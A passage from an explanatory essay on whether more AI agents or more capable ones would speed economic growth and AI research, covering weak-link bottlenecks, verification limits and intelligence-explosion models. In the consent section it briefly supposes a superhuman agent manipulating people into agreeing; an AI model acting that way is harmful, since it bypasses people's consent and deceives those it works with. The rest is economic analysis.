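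*Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay from the time of GPT-4, makes a similar argument from the record of computers. They were astronomically better than people at multiplication and better by a smaller margin at chess, but could not yet match a competent software engineer. If the advantage shrinks as tasks become more open-ended, there may be a ceiling not far above human ability. The essay allows that this pattern might be temporary. AI has since improved at software engineering, which weakens the pattern but doesn't show how far AI could surpass people at the most open-ended work.

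The best reply is that small improvements compound over a long project. In the essay's example, a programmer who plans twice as many steps and takes twice as long over each needs four times as long in total. Errors compound even faster. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a 1,000-step project, an agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes 37% of the time. Few people would notice the difference between these agents in an hour's conversation. So even if Chollet is right that little room for improvement remains in any single judgement, more capable agents could still complete projects that others almost never do.

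This reply has limits too. If agents can detect and correct their mistakes, the weaker agent also finishes, only more slowly. And taking more care at each step doesn't help an agent predict an election that depends on chance.

Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if it never becomes much more intelligent than people, partly because companies can build more of it, as they can't with people. He also thinks AI may be able to use patterns too complex for a person to grasp, which he calls "cloud laws". Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress, but language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding such rules. Smith suggests that economies or turbulent air may have similar patterns.

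People could not make up for this by working in larger groups, because each person can take in only part of such a pattern and has to compress it into words before anyone else can use it. A single AI model can take in far more at once. If Smith is right, no number of people could do this, but it might not require a superhuman reasoner, because the advantage comes from memory and speed. Language is the only clear example he gives.

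### Thought, data, experiments and consent

Superhuman agents have the clearest advantage when the necessary information already exists and someone only has to think of the answer. Most proofs are like this, although ordinary agents can still find some of them by trying repeatedly.

Neither more agents nor more capable ones can work out an answer by reasoning alone if the data are missing. Suppose a town's doctors want to know why a disease is spreading, but nobody has recorded who caught it or when. A thousand agents could gather that information faster if it can be found by reading files or calling patients. A more capable agent might realise that a single measurement would settle the question, so the town would need much less data.

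Superhuman agents could also make better use of limited experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test ten drug candidates a year, and one in 50 of the candidates that ordinary agents propose works. Finding a drug then takes five years on average. A million more ordinary agents would only lengthen the queue of candidates, unless together they could tell which were most promising. If one in five of a superhuman agent's candidates works, the average wait falls to six months because the laboratory tests fewer failures. But if the drug then needs a three-year trial in patients, choosing better candidates doesn't shorten that trial.

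Some changes require people to agree. A new drug, for example, needs patients to volunteer for trials and a regulator to approve it. A thousand ordinary agents could answer more of their questions than one could, but they couldn't consent for them. A superhuman agent might design a trial that more patients would accept, or find a compromise that neither side in a dispute had thought of. It might also be better at manipulating people into agreeing, which would speed up the change only by bypassing their consent.

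## Which bottlenecks would slow growth, and which kind of progress removes them?

A car factory that makes ten times as many engines but no more brakes can't sell any more cars. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They divide production into tasks and assume the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so the tasks that machines can't do are "weak links" that limit total output.

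By 2016, the fastest computer did arithmetic more than a hundred billion times as fast as a wartime computer, but economic growth had not accelerated. Aghion and colleagues explain that when one activity becomes much more productive, its price falls and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. A growing share of spending then goes to activities that improve slowly, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

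### The weak-link formula

Suppose an economy has n equally important tasks, X₁ is the amount done of the first task, and so on. If ε is the elasticity of substitution, total output is

Y = [(X₁^((ε−1)/ε) + … + Xₙ^((ε−1)/ε)) ÷ n]^(ε/(ε−1))

When ε is 0.5, this simplifies to

Y = n ÷ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/Xₙ)

If ten tasks each have an output of 1, total output is 10 ÷ 10 = 1. If AI makes five of them instantaneous, their terms in the sum fall to zero and total output rises to 10 ÷ 5 = 2. If the workers from those five tasks then move to the other five, each remaining task gets twice the labour and total output rises to 10 ÷ (5 × ½) = 4. If AI makes nine tasks instantaneous, total output is 10 if workers stay where they are and 100 if they all move to the last task.

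The limits depend heavily on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Half of tasks, workers stay | Half, workers move | 90% of tasks, workers stay | 90%, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In this formula, more agents increase output on the tasks AI can already do, while more capable agents increase the number of tasks it can do. If the elasticity is 0.5, AI does five of the ten tasks, and workers don't move between tasks, a tenfold increase in AI output on those five tasks raises total output from 1 to 1.82. Adding even more agents can't raise it above 2. Agents that can do a sixth task raise that limit to 2.5.

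The American record suggests that productivity growth has depended most on machines taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that private businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. Productivity growth here means growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. The estimate is rough, partly because the economists used ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when.

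### How strong are the weak links?

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating new tasks, which makes replacement easier, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. Spending on computers also fits a low value. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

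With an elasticity of 0.3, even infinite productivity in one kind of work can add little to total output. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and making all of it instantaneous would raise the total by less than 1%. If AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by about 18%, assuming the displaced workers stayed idle. If they all moved to the remaining human work and did it equally well, the gain would be nearly 50% by the same formula.

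Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth with a model in which automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These numbers come from a preliminary version and may change.

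Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) considers even the fast case too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to economists taking weak links more seriously than AI researchers do. The elasticity matters as much as the date of automation. At exactly 1, no task is essential, and Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then explode with only half the tasks in production and research automated, if new ideas raise output strongly enough.

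The drag may also be weaker over the next few years. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over a decade, compared with economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1. In the paper's model, cost disease reduces the gain only slightly if buyers readily switch between industries' products, or if workers and capital can move.

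Coey (2025) points out that AI could transform whole sectors and greatly raise living standards even if cost disease kept total growth slow.

### Could partial automation still cause a surge?

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), economist Matt Clancy and AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated what would happen if AI could do most or all of the work people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, lasting at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance once such AI existed, while Clancy gave it 10% to 20%.

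Clancy compares invention to an assembly line, which moves at the speed of its slowest worker. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the other tasks. If inventions also get harder, so that every task needs 1% more hours each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays constant. He thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, when machines took over work on docks, on assembly lines and in calculation without making growth accelerate. To speed up growth, AI would have to take over tasks much faster, or all of them.

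Besiroglu replies that AI will probably take over tasks much faster. Even if AI could never do 25% of tasks, he expects automating the other 75% to raise output 10 to 100 times. If that happened within a few decades, growth would be extremely fast for a while. The weak-link formula gives gains of that size for elasticities between about 0.4 and 0.7, if workers move to the remaining tasks. This table shows the limits when AI makes 75% of tasks instantaneous, leaving out all other sources of growth.

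| Elasticity | Workers | Output multiplies by | Average growth if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | stay | 1.8 | 6% | 2% |
| 0.3 | move | 7.2 | 22% | 7% |
| 0.5 | stay | 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.5 | move | 16 | 32% | 10% |

Growth could therefore surge to explosive rates while people still do a quarter of all tasks, but only if automation is fast, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is fairly high, and workers change jobs quickly. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* similarly argues that rapid partial automation, in less than ten years, could cause a short surge, but that there could be no surge if AI can't do 25% of tasks and tasks are strong complements.

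Clancy objects that the same reasoning would have predicted surges in growth in the past, since companies could build as many cranes and industrial robots as they liked. Besiroglu answers that each of those machines automated a small part of production and required expensive changes around it, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. He adds that bottlenecks attract investment because removing them is valuable, and that removing one allows all the output it was holding back. Clancy agrees that they attract investment, but says this has always been true and hasn't made growth accelerate.

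The historical record supports Clancy's view as long as AI spreads one task at a time. It is less informative about a system that could learn most jobs within a few years, because no earlier machine could do that. Even with such a system, the highest figures in the table would apply only if three-quarters of the workforce found and learned other work within a decade. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu suggested that any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable.

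### Would AI eventually do all essential work?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines a bottleneck more strictly. Work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality and possibly the work of academic economists.

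He assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. Under these assumptions, AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work. Suppose people still did one such task themselves. As computing power grew, the output of every other task would rise while this one limited total output, so each extra hour of it would become more valuable. At some point, that value would exceed the cost of doing the task by computer, however high the cost was. Once computers do all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does science, but it stays finite as long as computing power does.

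The first assumption is about capability, and the second is about how many agents computing power can support. But the first also depends on quantity being able to replace quality. Restrepo writes that "quantity has a quality all its own", meaning that enough computing power can make up for any way a computer falls short of a person. That may be true of medical diagnosis, where a system could compare thousands of possible explanations, but he offers no evidence that it is true of all work.

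His model also shows how the scarce input can change. If software can do a task but chips are too expensive, more computing power speeds up automation. If chips are plentiful but no software can do the task, only greater capability helps.

### Physical work and robots

More AI agents can't do more physical work, such as carrying bricks, without more machines to control. Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines wherever the work requires it. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions that assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many things that are hard for people, such as advanced calculation, are easy for machines, while things people barely notice doing, such as walking across a cluttered room or picking up a cup, are hard for machines.

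In Bara's example, automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as automating an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22% a year, computers can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. In his account, people keep a lasting share of income only if some essential physical task can't be automated at any cost, or if computing power stops growing.

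The 92-year estimate depends mostly on the growth rate. At the recent pace of about 3.3-fold a year, the required hundred-million-fold increase would take about 15 years, but that is far more growth than today's chips and power stations could support. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, note that ordinary processors improved by 48% a year per dollar from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have recently improved much faster than that, but they eventually face the same physical limits.

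A task that can be automated may also not be worth automating. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, such as visual inspection. It found that in many cases employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

More capable agents would help more than additional ones here, because better control software could let the same robot do more jobs. They might also design cheaper robots. Aghion and colleagues model two possibilities for a superintelligence that improves physical technology. In one, physical productivity rises along with intelligence and output explodes, while in the other, physical productivity reaches a fixed ceiling and growth stops. The data don't show which is closer to the truth, and in either case somebody still has to build the robots. Once factories can build them in large numbers,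 the number of agents available to run them will matter too.

### Experiments that take calendar time

Researchers often have to wait for crops to grow, diseases to progress or prototypes to fail. Besiroglu thinks they could avoid much of this waiting by running many tests at once. Engineers who now launch a rocket, watch it explode and spend a year on the next design could instead launch dozens of designs at the same time.

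Suppose an engine has 1,024 settings, and each one-year test shows only whether the best setting is higher or lower than the one tested.

| Tests each year | Years needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Testing 31 settings at once saves eight years but requires 52 more tests. More agents can prepare and analyse those tests, but the time is saved only if there are 31 engines and test stands. A more capable agent might use existing data to rule out all but 32 settings, and could then finish in five years with five tests. Neither more agents nor a more capable one can shorten a one-year test.

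Besiroglu also expects better simulations to make some experiments unnecessary, especially for cars, rockets and chips. Clancy calls this speculative. Simulation should work best where scientists already know the equations, and worst in fields such as medicine, where they run experiments because they don't know how the body will respond. Having more agents and having more capable ones therefore both help, but more capable ones help most when tests are expensive.

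### Checking what agents produce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarcest input in an economy full of agents will be people's capacity to check their work. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. This gives four kinds of work:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
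|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Agents do it safely | Agents do it with hidden errors |
| Hard to automate | People do it, and others can check it | People do it by experience and judgement |

The theory fits the first popular uses of AI, which were chat, images and short pieces of code that people can check in seconds. As agents take on longer projects, more of their work falls in the top right cell, where a company may profit from using unchecked work while the mistakes harm other people.

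More agents make the human review bottleneck worse. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per report, she can check 32 in an eight-hour day. A company whose agents write 3,200 reports a day needs 100 reviewers, and if it doubles the number of agents, it needs 200. Agents that make fewer mistakes reduce this work only once their record is good enough that reviewers can stop checking every report and check, say, one in ten.

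Agents could check one another, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence when the agents share blind spots. For example, if 5% of reports contain an error and a second agent misses 5% of errors, 0.25% of reports still contain an error after checking. But if the agents share a blind spot that hides 30% of errors, and the second agent misses 5% of the rest, that figure rises to about 1.7%. Adding more copies of the same agent as checkers can't bring it below 1.5%.

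More capable agents can relieve the bottleneck if they make their work easier to verify, as when they write a proof that a computer can check. There is no equivalent for a business strategy or a long legal opinion. People may also become worse at checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that experts develop their judgement by doing routine work when they are young, and that agents are taking over that work. Their argument is theoretical and would be stronger with measurements of how much checking different jobs need.

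Unchecked work can be especially harmful in an economy with weak links. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one essential link can do great harm. For example, someone could use AI to hack the financial system without first automating the rest of the economy.

### Regulation and consent

In the United States, a new drug needs clinical trials, a new building needs planning permission, and doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. Clancy expects governments to adapt such rules to AI eventually, but slowly, through democratic politics. A thousand agents could write a thousand planning applications overnight, but most would wait at an office that decided 200 a year. The office could use agents too, but only if the law and the public allowed them to make or prepare decisions.

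More capable agents could collect better evidence or find a design that meets the existing rules, but they can't grant permission. When both sides in a dispute have better agents, Clancy expects an arms race that may leave the outcome unchanged.

Besiroglu's doubts about regulation rest partly on his estimate that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and a government would need extraordinary surveillance to control it. Epoch AI notes that the largest training projects are easier to regulate because they need so much equipment. Both arguments have little historical evidence to support them, since governments have rarely tried to restrict a technology this valuable.

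### Energy and materials

In Besiroglu's view, a resource would seriously limit growth only if the economy needed it, even advanced technology struggled to replace it, and its supply could not increase about tenfold. He knows of no resource that clearly meets all three conditions. This fits his and Erdil's estimate that land and energy have room to expand a hundredfold.

Building the mines and power stations in time may be harder. More agents could help plan and manage construction, but people or robots would still have to do the physical work. Thompson and colleagues think rare minerals could be a bottleneck even in an economy that has automated all labour. More capable agents might find substitutes for them.

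Some limits come from physics, and no agent can remove them. Aghion and colleagues give the example of Carnot's theorem, which limits the efficiency of power plants. A plant that takes in heat at 600°C and releases it at 27°C can turn at most about 66% of that heat into electricity. A more capable agent might design a plant that gets closer to the limit, or one that doesn't burn fuel.

Clancy accepts that no single bottleneck, whether materials, time or regulation, would stop explosive growth. He expects many small ones to add up, with different ones holding back different industries. This is hard to test in advance, but it is a better argument than claiming the world will run out of a particular metal.

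### Services that people want from other people

Thompson and colleagues argue that sport has value because people struggle and achieve something, so computing power can't replace the athletes. Nobody would pay to watch robots run the Olympic marathon in ten minutes, or at least not for the same reasons. Clancy adds that people still go to concerts, although they can stay at home and listen to the best performances ever recorded.

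Restrepo suspects that this preference is weaker than it looks. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked a human touch. More capable agents could overcome the preference where people mainly want the result, as they do in medicine, but neither more agents nor better ones would help where people specifically want a human to do the work.

Such work need not limit growth, since the economy can grow without more marathons. It would become a bottleneck if people spent a growing share of their income on it as they got richer, and Thompson and colleagues note that rising incomes shift spending towards health care, education and entertainment. In the extreme case, machines would make everything else almost free, and measured growth would slow to the rate at which teachers, nurses and musicians got better at their work. Jones and Tonetti assume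 that people improve at such tasks by about 0.5% a year.

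## Does AI research speed itself up through more agents or more capable ones?

An AI company can use more agents for its own research if it makes its model cheaper to run, and it can give them research that used to need people if it trains a better model. Faster AI research would therefore increase both the number of agents and their capability.

Part of AI's recent progress comes from buying more chips and hiring more staff. In a software intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating without either, because AI's own research would sustain it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI works out how fast the number and capability of agents would have to grow for that to happen.

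### Two ceilings on research

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do some. The number of human researchers and the amount of inference compute stay fixed, and ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Better AI technology makes AI more efficient at the tasks it can already do and also raises its capability, which in this model means only the share of tasks it can do. The tasks are complements, so the weak-link formula applies to research as it does to the economy.

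Let L be the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labour that the compute supplies, measured in equivalent researchers. If α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research output has two ceilings:

research output ≤ L + X

research output ≤ L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The first ceiling is the total labour available. The second is what people could achieve if AI did its share of the tasks instantly and they all worked on the rest. This table applies the model with Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of 0.61 and shows research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

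| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 210 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 100 | 960 | 130,000 |

Suppose AI can do half the tasks and the company makes it a hundred times as efficient. AI labour rises from 10 to 1,000 times human labour, but research output rises only from 4.3 to 5.8, because only people can do the other half of the tasks.

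If AI labour stays at ten times human labour and the company raises the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99%, output stays at about 11. The agents can do more kinds of work, but the same compute is spread across all of it, so each task gets less. If the company improves both efficiency and capability, output can rise from 4.3 to 960.

For progress to keep accelerating, both ceilings have to rise faster than research gets harder. Tadepalli expresses this as two rates of return, which both have to be above 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the second ceiling doubles. A capability return of 3 can't make up for an efficiency return of 0.9, because the lower return eventually determines how fast progress goes.

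### Better work counts as efficiency

In this model, efficiency includes better work as well as lower costs. If a new AI system writes better code for the same price, its efficiency has risen, since AI could already write code. Even an agent with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue would count as more efficient at that task, not more capable.

In the model, quality and quantity are therefore still interchangeable within a task, so enough adequate attempts at choosing a research direction equal one brilliant choice. Tadepalli acknowledges this, but finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The assumption matters for interpreting his results because, if efficiency holds research back, the remedy could be either cheaper agents, which a company can run in larger numbers, or agents that do the same tasks far better.

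### Measuring the efficiency return

If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli measures both growth rates in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 2.5-fold growth in a year is 0.92 log points.

He averages four estimates of efficiency growth. The last column shows the return that each would give by itself.

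| What the estimate measures | Growth per year | Log points | Weight | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper chips | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| The same for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
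| Training improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on the scale of training | 1.1-fold | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 0.92. For research effort, he uses the growth of staff at leading AI companies since late 2022, which is 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. The efficiency return is then 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, which means each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. A 2-fold gain would be just enough to keep progress from slowing.

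That margin is too small to be meaningful. Only the first estimate measures the cost of running AI, which determines how many agents a company can afford. That estimate comes from a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025. The definition of research effort matters just as much. If effort includes the compute that companies use for experiments, it grows by about 1.15 log points a year, and the efficiency return falls to 0.80.

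### Measuring the capability return

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, let alone one showing which of them AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He assumes AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. To work out what share of the work AI can do as the horizon grows, he also needs to know how researchers' hours divide between short and long tasks.

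He estimates this from 96 of METR's test tasks, which skilled people have completed while being timed. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. If people have to do 100 hours of work now, they would have to do 40 after one doubling, 16 after two and about 6 after three.

More training compute also lengthens the horizon, and the model holds compute fixed, so he counts only the 46% of horizon growth that another study attributes to better software. The calculation is

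capability return = 1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45

The 1.31 describes how work divides between short and long tasks, 0.458 is the software share before rounding, and 0.39 is one minus the elasticity of substitution. The 1.93 is the growth of the horizon in log points, and 0.86 is again the growth of research effort. Each doubling of research effort divides the human-only share of tasks by about 2.5, which raises the second ceiling about elevenfold.

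This looks well above 1, but it depends on the estimate of 1.31, which comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, the estimate drops from 1.31 to 0.52 and the capability return falls to about 1.4. The return also falls to about 1.4 if tasks can't substitute for each other at all, and to about 0.5 with both changes.

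METR's tasks also have a clear scope, and a computer can score most of them. Much research has neither feature. A scientist may spend months deciding which question is worth asking, and AI's progress on well-defined tasks might not carry over to that kind of work.

### What the 49% means

To account for these uncertainties, Tadepalli gave each input a range and drew 200,000 random combinations. In 56% of them the efficiency return was above 1, and in 85% the capability return was. In 49% both were above 1, so an explosion occurred in about half the simulations.

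The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Better data on how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance would therefore help answer the question more than better data on anything else in the model.

The 49% is the share of draws in which the model produces a software intelligence explosion, not the probability that one will happen. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, not to reflect how likely each value is, and different reasonable ranges would give a different share. A probability would also have to account for the chance that future research won't follow past trends, or that the model is wrong.

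### Chips for experiments

The model includes the compute that runs agents, but not the compute for experiments or for training new AI models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training whose results it didn't release directly. The other 10% went to the final training of its products.

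If researchers need experiments, additional agents will mostly wait for chips to run them on. Each agent also runs on chips that can't be used for experiments at the same time. A more capable agent could choose better experiments, but it would still need to run some.

The evidence on how far thinking can replace experiments is inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour in two ways. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was about 2.6, which would let extra labour make up for a shortage of chips. When they assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was about zero, which would make extra labour useless without more chips. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, but some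 improvements work only at large scale, so the elasticity probably differs between kinds of research.

### Estimates that assume full automation

Earlier studies combined the number of AI agents and their ability into a single measure of AI labour. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume AI can do all of AI research and ask whether progress would then accelerate. Because no human-only tasks are left, acceleration requires only one return to be above 1. They estimate this return to be between 1 and 4 by comparing how quickly software has improved in several fields with the growth of research effort.

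Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated this return for language models and computer vision, Davidson and Houlden (2025) for computer vision, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) for computer chess.

The size of the return, r, strongly affects how fast research proceeds. Suppose AI does all the research, compute stays fixed and no effort is duplicated. Each time cumulative research doubles, the next doubling needs twice as much work, but the supply of AI labour has grown by a factor of 2^r. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The last column shows how long the tenth doubling would take if the first took a year.

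| Estimate | Central value | Range | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.9 years |
| Tadepalli, efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.4 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.4 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, language | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4 days |
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | none | 1–4 | 1 year to a quarter of a second |

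Most of the central values are above 1, but the ranges are wide and most include values at which progress would slow down. A return barely above 1 would produce an explosion, but for years it would be hard to distinguish from steady growth.

### How long each turn of the loop takes

Researchers have to finish one AI improvement before they can use it to make the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time this takes the generation time. Nobody could double the world's AI research in a quarter of a second, for example, because training and testing a model takes much longer. Growth models leave out this delay because they treat progress as continuous.

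He illustrates its importance with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers design faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, for example because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip. After five years, the computers have doubled in speed nine times and are 512 times as fast. From then on, their speed grows 16-fold a year. This is extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, so their speed never becomes infinite.

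Ord proves that growth of this kind can become infinite in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The improvements must continue without limit, and the generation times must shrink fast enough to have a finite total. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on add up to two years. Times of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on also get shorter, but their total has no limit. Making each improvement larger can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly.

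The time each round of improvement takes varies widely. An agent can rewrite the software that connects it to its tools in seconds. Developing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord expects the quick improvements to run out soon unless the slower ones continue too.

More agents can shorten the parts of a cycle that they can divide among themselves, such as writing code and analysing results, but not a training run that already uses all the available chips. More capable agents might find a faster way to train, which would cut the generation time directly. But Ord thinks each kind of improvement eventually reaches a minimum time. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up from a human pace to a machine pace, continue at about that rate, and then level off.

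This would not necessarily make AI progress manageable. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

Ord also points out that models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion", in which the amount of AI work grows but its intelligence doesn't have to. He treats them as a rough lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful. It is still unclear how an explosion in intelligence itself would go, partly because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence.

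### Is the loop strong enough today?

Tadepalli's two conditions describe what would happen in the long run, after AI had taken over most research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself now. They multiply three quantities:

- how much efficiency improves when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
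- how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency improves

Efficiency here is measured by the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. If their product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating by itself.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents became available, based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers. The feedback from AI capability to AI research is therefore about three-fifths as strong as it would need to be, but they find ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

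Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration in a note for METR (2026) a very loose first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

This result is compatible with Tadepalli's. When AI can do only some research tasks, improving it adds relatively little, as the first row of the research output table shows. The loop should get stronger as people have fewer tasks left to do, so a loop that can't sustain itself in 2026 could do so later, though the 9% doesn't show whether it will.

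This feedback could also get stronger for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, the total only halves. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause spurts of growth that later fade.

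AI might also improve mainly at research whose results a computer can check, such as making training cheaper. AI research could then accelerate while agents made little progress at the work most businesses need. The rest of the economy would have more agents available, but they might still not be capable enough to use.

A company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips, which creates another feedback loop. The definition of a software intelligence explosion excludes this loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, but those loops could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone were not enough.

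### Reasons to expect a slowdown

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model that Bostrom uses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough. For example, a model published in 1960 projected from past growth that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

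He also argues that ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

Tadepalli, and Cunningham and colleagues, already include this effect in their models and ask whether AI labour can grow quickly enough to overcome it. Thorstad accepts that some models include it, but replies that even a small decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of improvement. Estimates of the returns vary widely, which supports his caution more than a confident prediction of either outcome.

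Thorstad next raises the weak-link problem, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. Tadepalli answers, in effect, that AI keeps taking over more of the tasks that hold research back. This usually happens fast enough in his simulations, but they leave out experiments, which may be the most important bottleneck.

Physical limits are another obstacle, since transistors can't become smaller than atoms and chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits are a weaker argument against a software intelligence explosion, which requires no new chips. Software has limits too, because at some point no better program will exist for the available hardware, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

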